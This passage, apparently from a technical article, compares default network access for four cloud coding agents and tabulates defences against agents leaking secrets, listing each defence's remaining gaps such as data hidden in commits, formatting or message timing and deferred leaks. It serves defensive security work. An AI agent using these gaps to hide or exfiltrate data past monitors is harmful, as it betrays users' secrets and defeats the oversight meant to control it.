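Codex's cloud version installs packages before the agent starts, then by default runs the agent without internet access. The agent therefore can't fetch a package it discovers it needs halfway through. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* warns that turning the connection back on exposes users to prompt injection and theft of code or secrets, and advises them to allow only the sites and types of request they need.

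Other companies have chosen more open defaults. Anthropic lets Claude Code's cloud sessions reach package registries and other listed sites. GitHub's firewall for Copilot's agent also allows sites that host dependencies, and adds a warning to the pull request when it blocks a connection. Cursor gives its cloud agents internet access by default and lets customers restrict it. The table summarises documentation from April to November 2026.

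| Cloud agent | Default network access while it works | Limit or exception |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | None | Users can turn it on |
| Claude Code | Package registries and other listed sites | GitHub, connectors and services with network secrets use separate routes |
| Copilot | GitHub's own hosts and a list of dependency sites | The firewall covers only processes that the agent starts |
| Cursor | Open internet | Customers can restrict the sites |

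Codex has the safest default against direct uploads, and Cursor has the most convenient one for developers. This difference matters much less for a password hidden in a commit, since all four products are built to deliver the agent's code. Cursor and GitHub both sign their agents' commits, but a signature doesn't reveal hidden data. Anthropic's GitHub proxy blocks GitHub API requests for repositories outside the session. It doesn't limit which branches the agent can update, so companies using it have to set that rule on GitHub.

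### The defences side by side

Deferred leaks in the table are those like the crash reporter's.

| Defence | Form of leak addressed | Cost | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrets kept outside the sandbox | Plain and disguised leaks of those secrets | Test data or a trusted go-between | Data the agent can still read; deferred leaks |
| Short-lived, narrow credentials | Plain and disguised leaks that someone reads later | Issuing and cancelling tokens | Immediate misuse; customer data, which never expires |
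| A run with a false secret | Plain and disguised leaks, with a guarantee | Extra runs if secret outputs matter; bugs that depend on the real value | Secrets the task is about; deferred leaks |
| Information-flow control | Plain and disguised leaks after the agent reads a secret | Slower work, approvals and blocked tasks | Exceptions to the rules, mistaken approvals, uploads from outside the sandbox |
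| Canonicalization | Data hidden in layout, order or unusual characters | Less freedom in style; occasional breakage | Names, comments and design |
| Metere's egress monitor | Data hidden in messages and their timing | Altered and delayed messages | Untested encodings; most program code |
| Reproducible builds and provenance | Data or code added after the commit | Controlled build tools and independent rebuilding | Anything already in the source |
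| CI without secrets, and approval before code runs | Deferred leaks on build machines | Delay and reviewers' time | Approved code; leaks on users' machines and servers |
| Network limits | Direct uploads | Missing packages and information | Allowed services and **the commit itself** |
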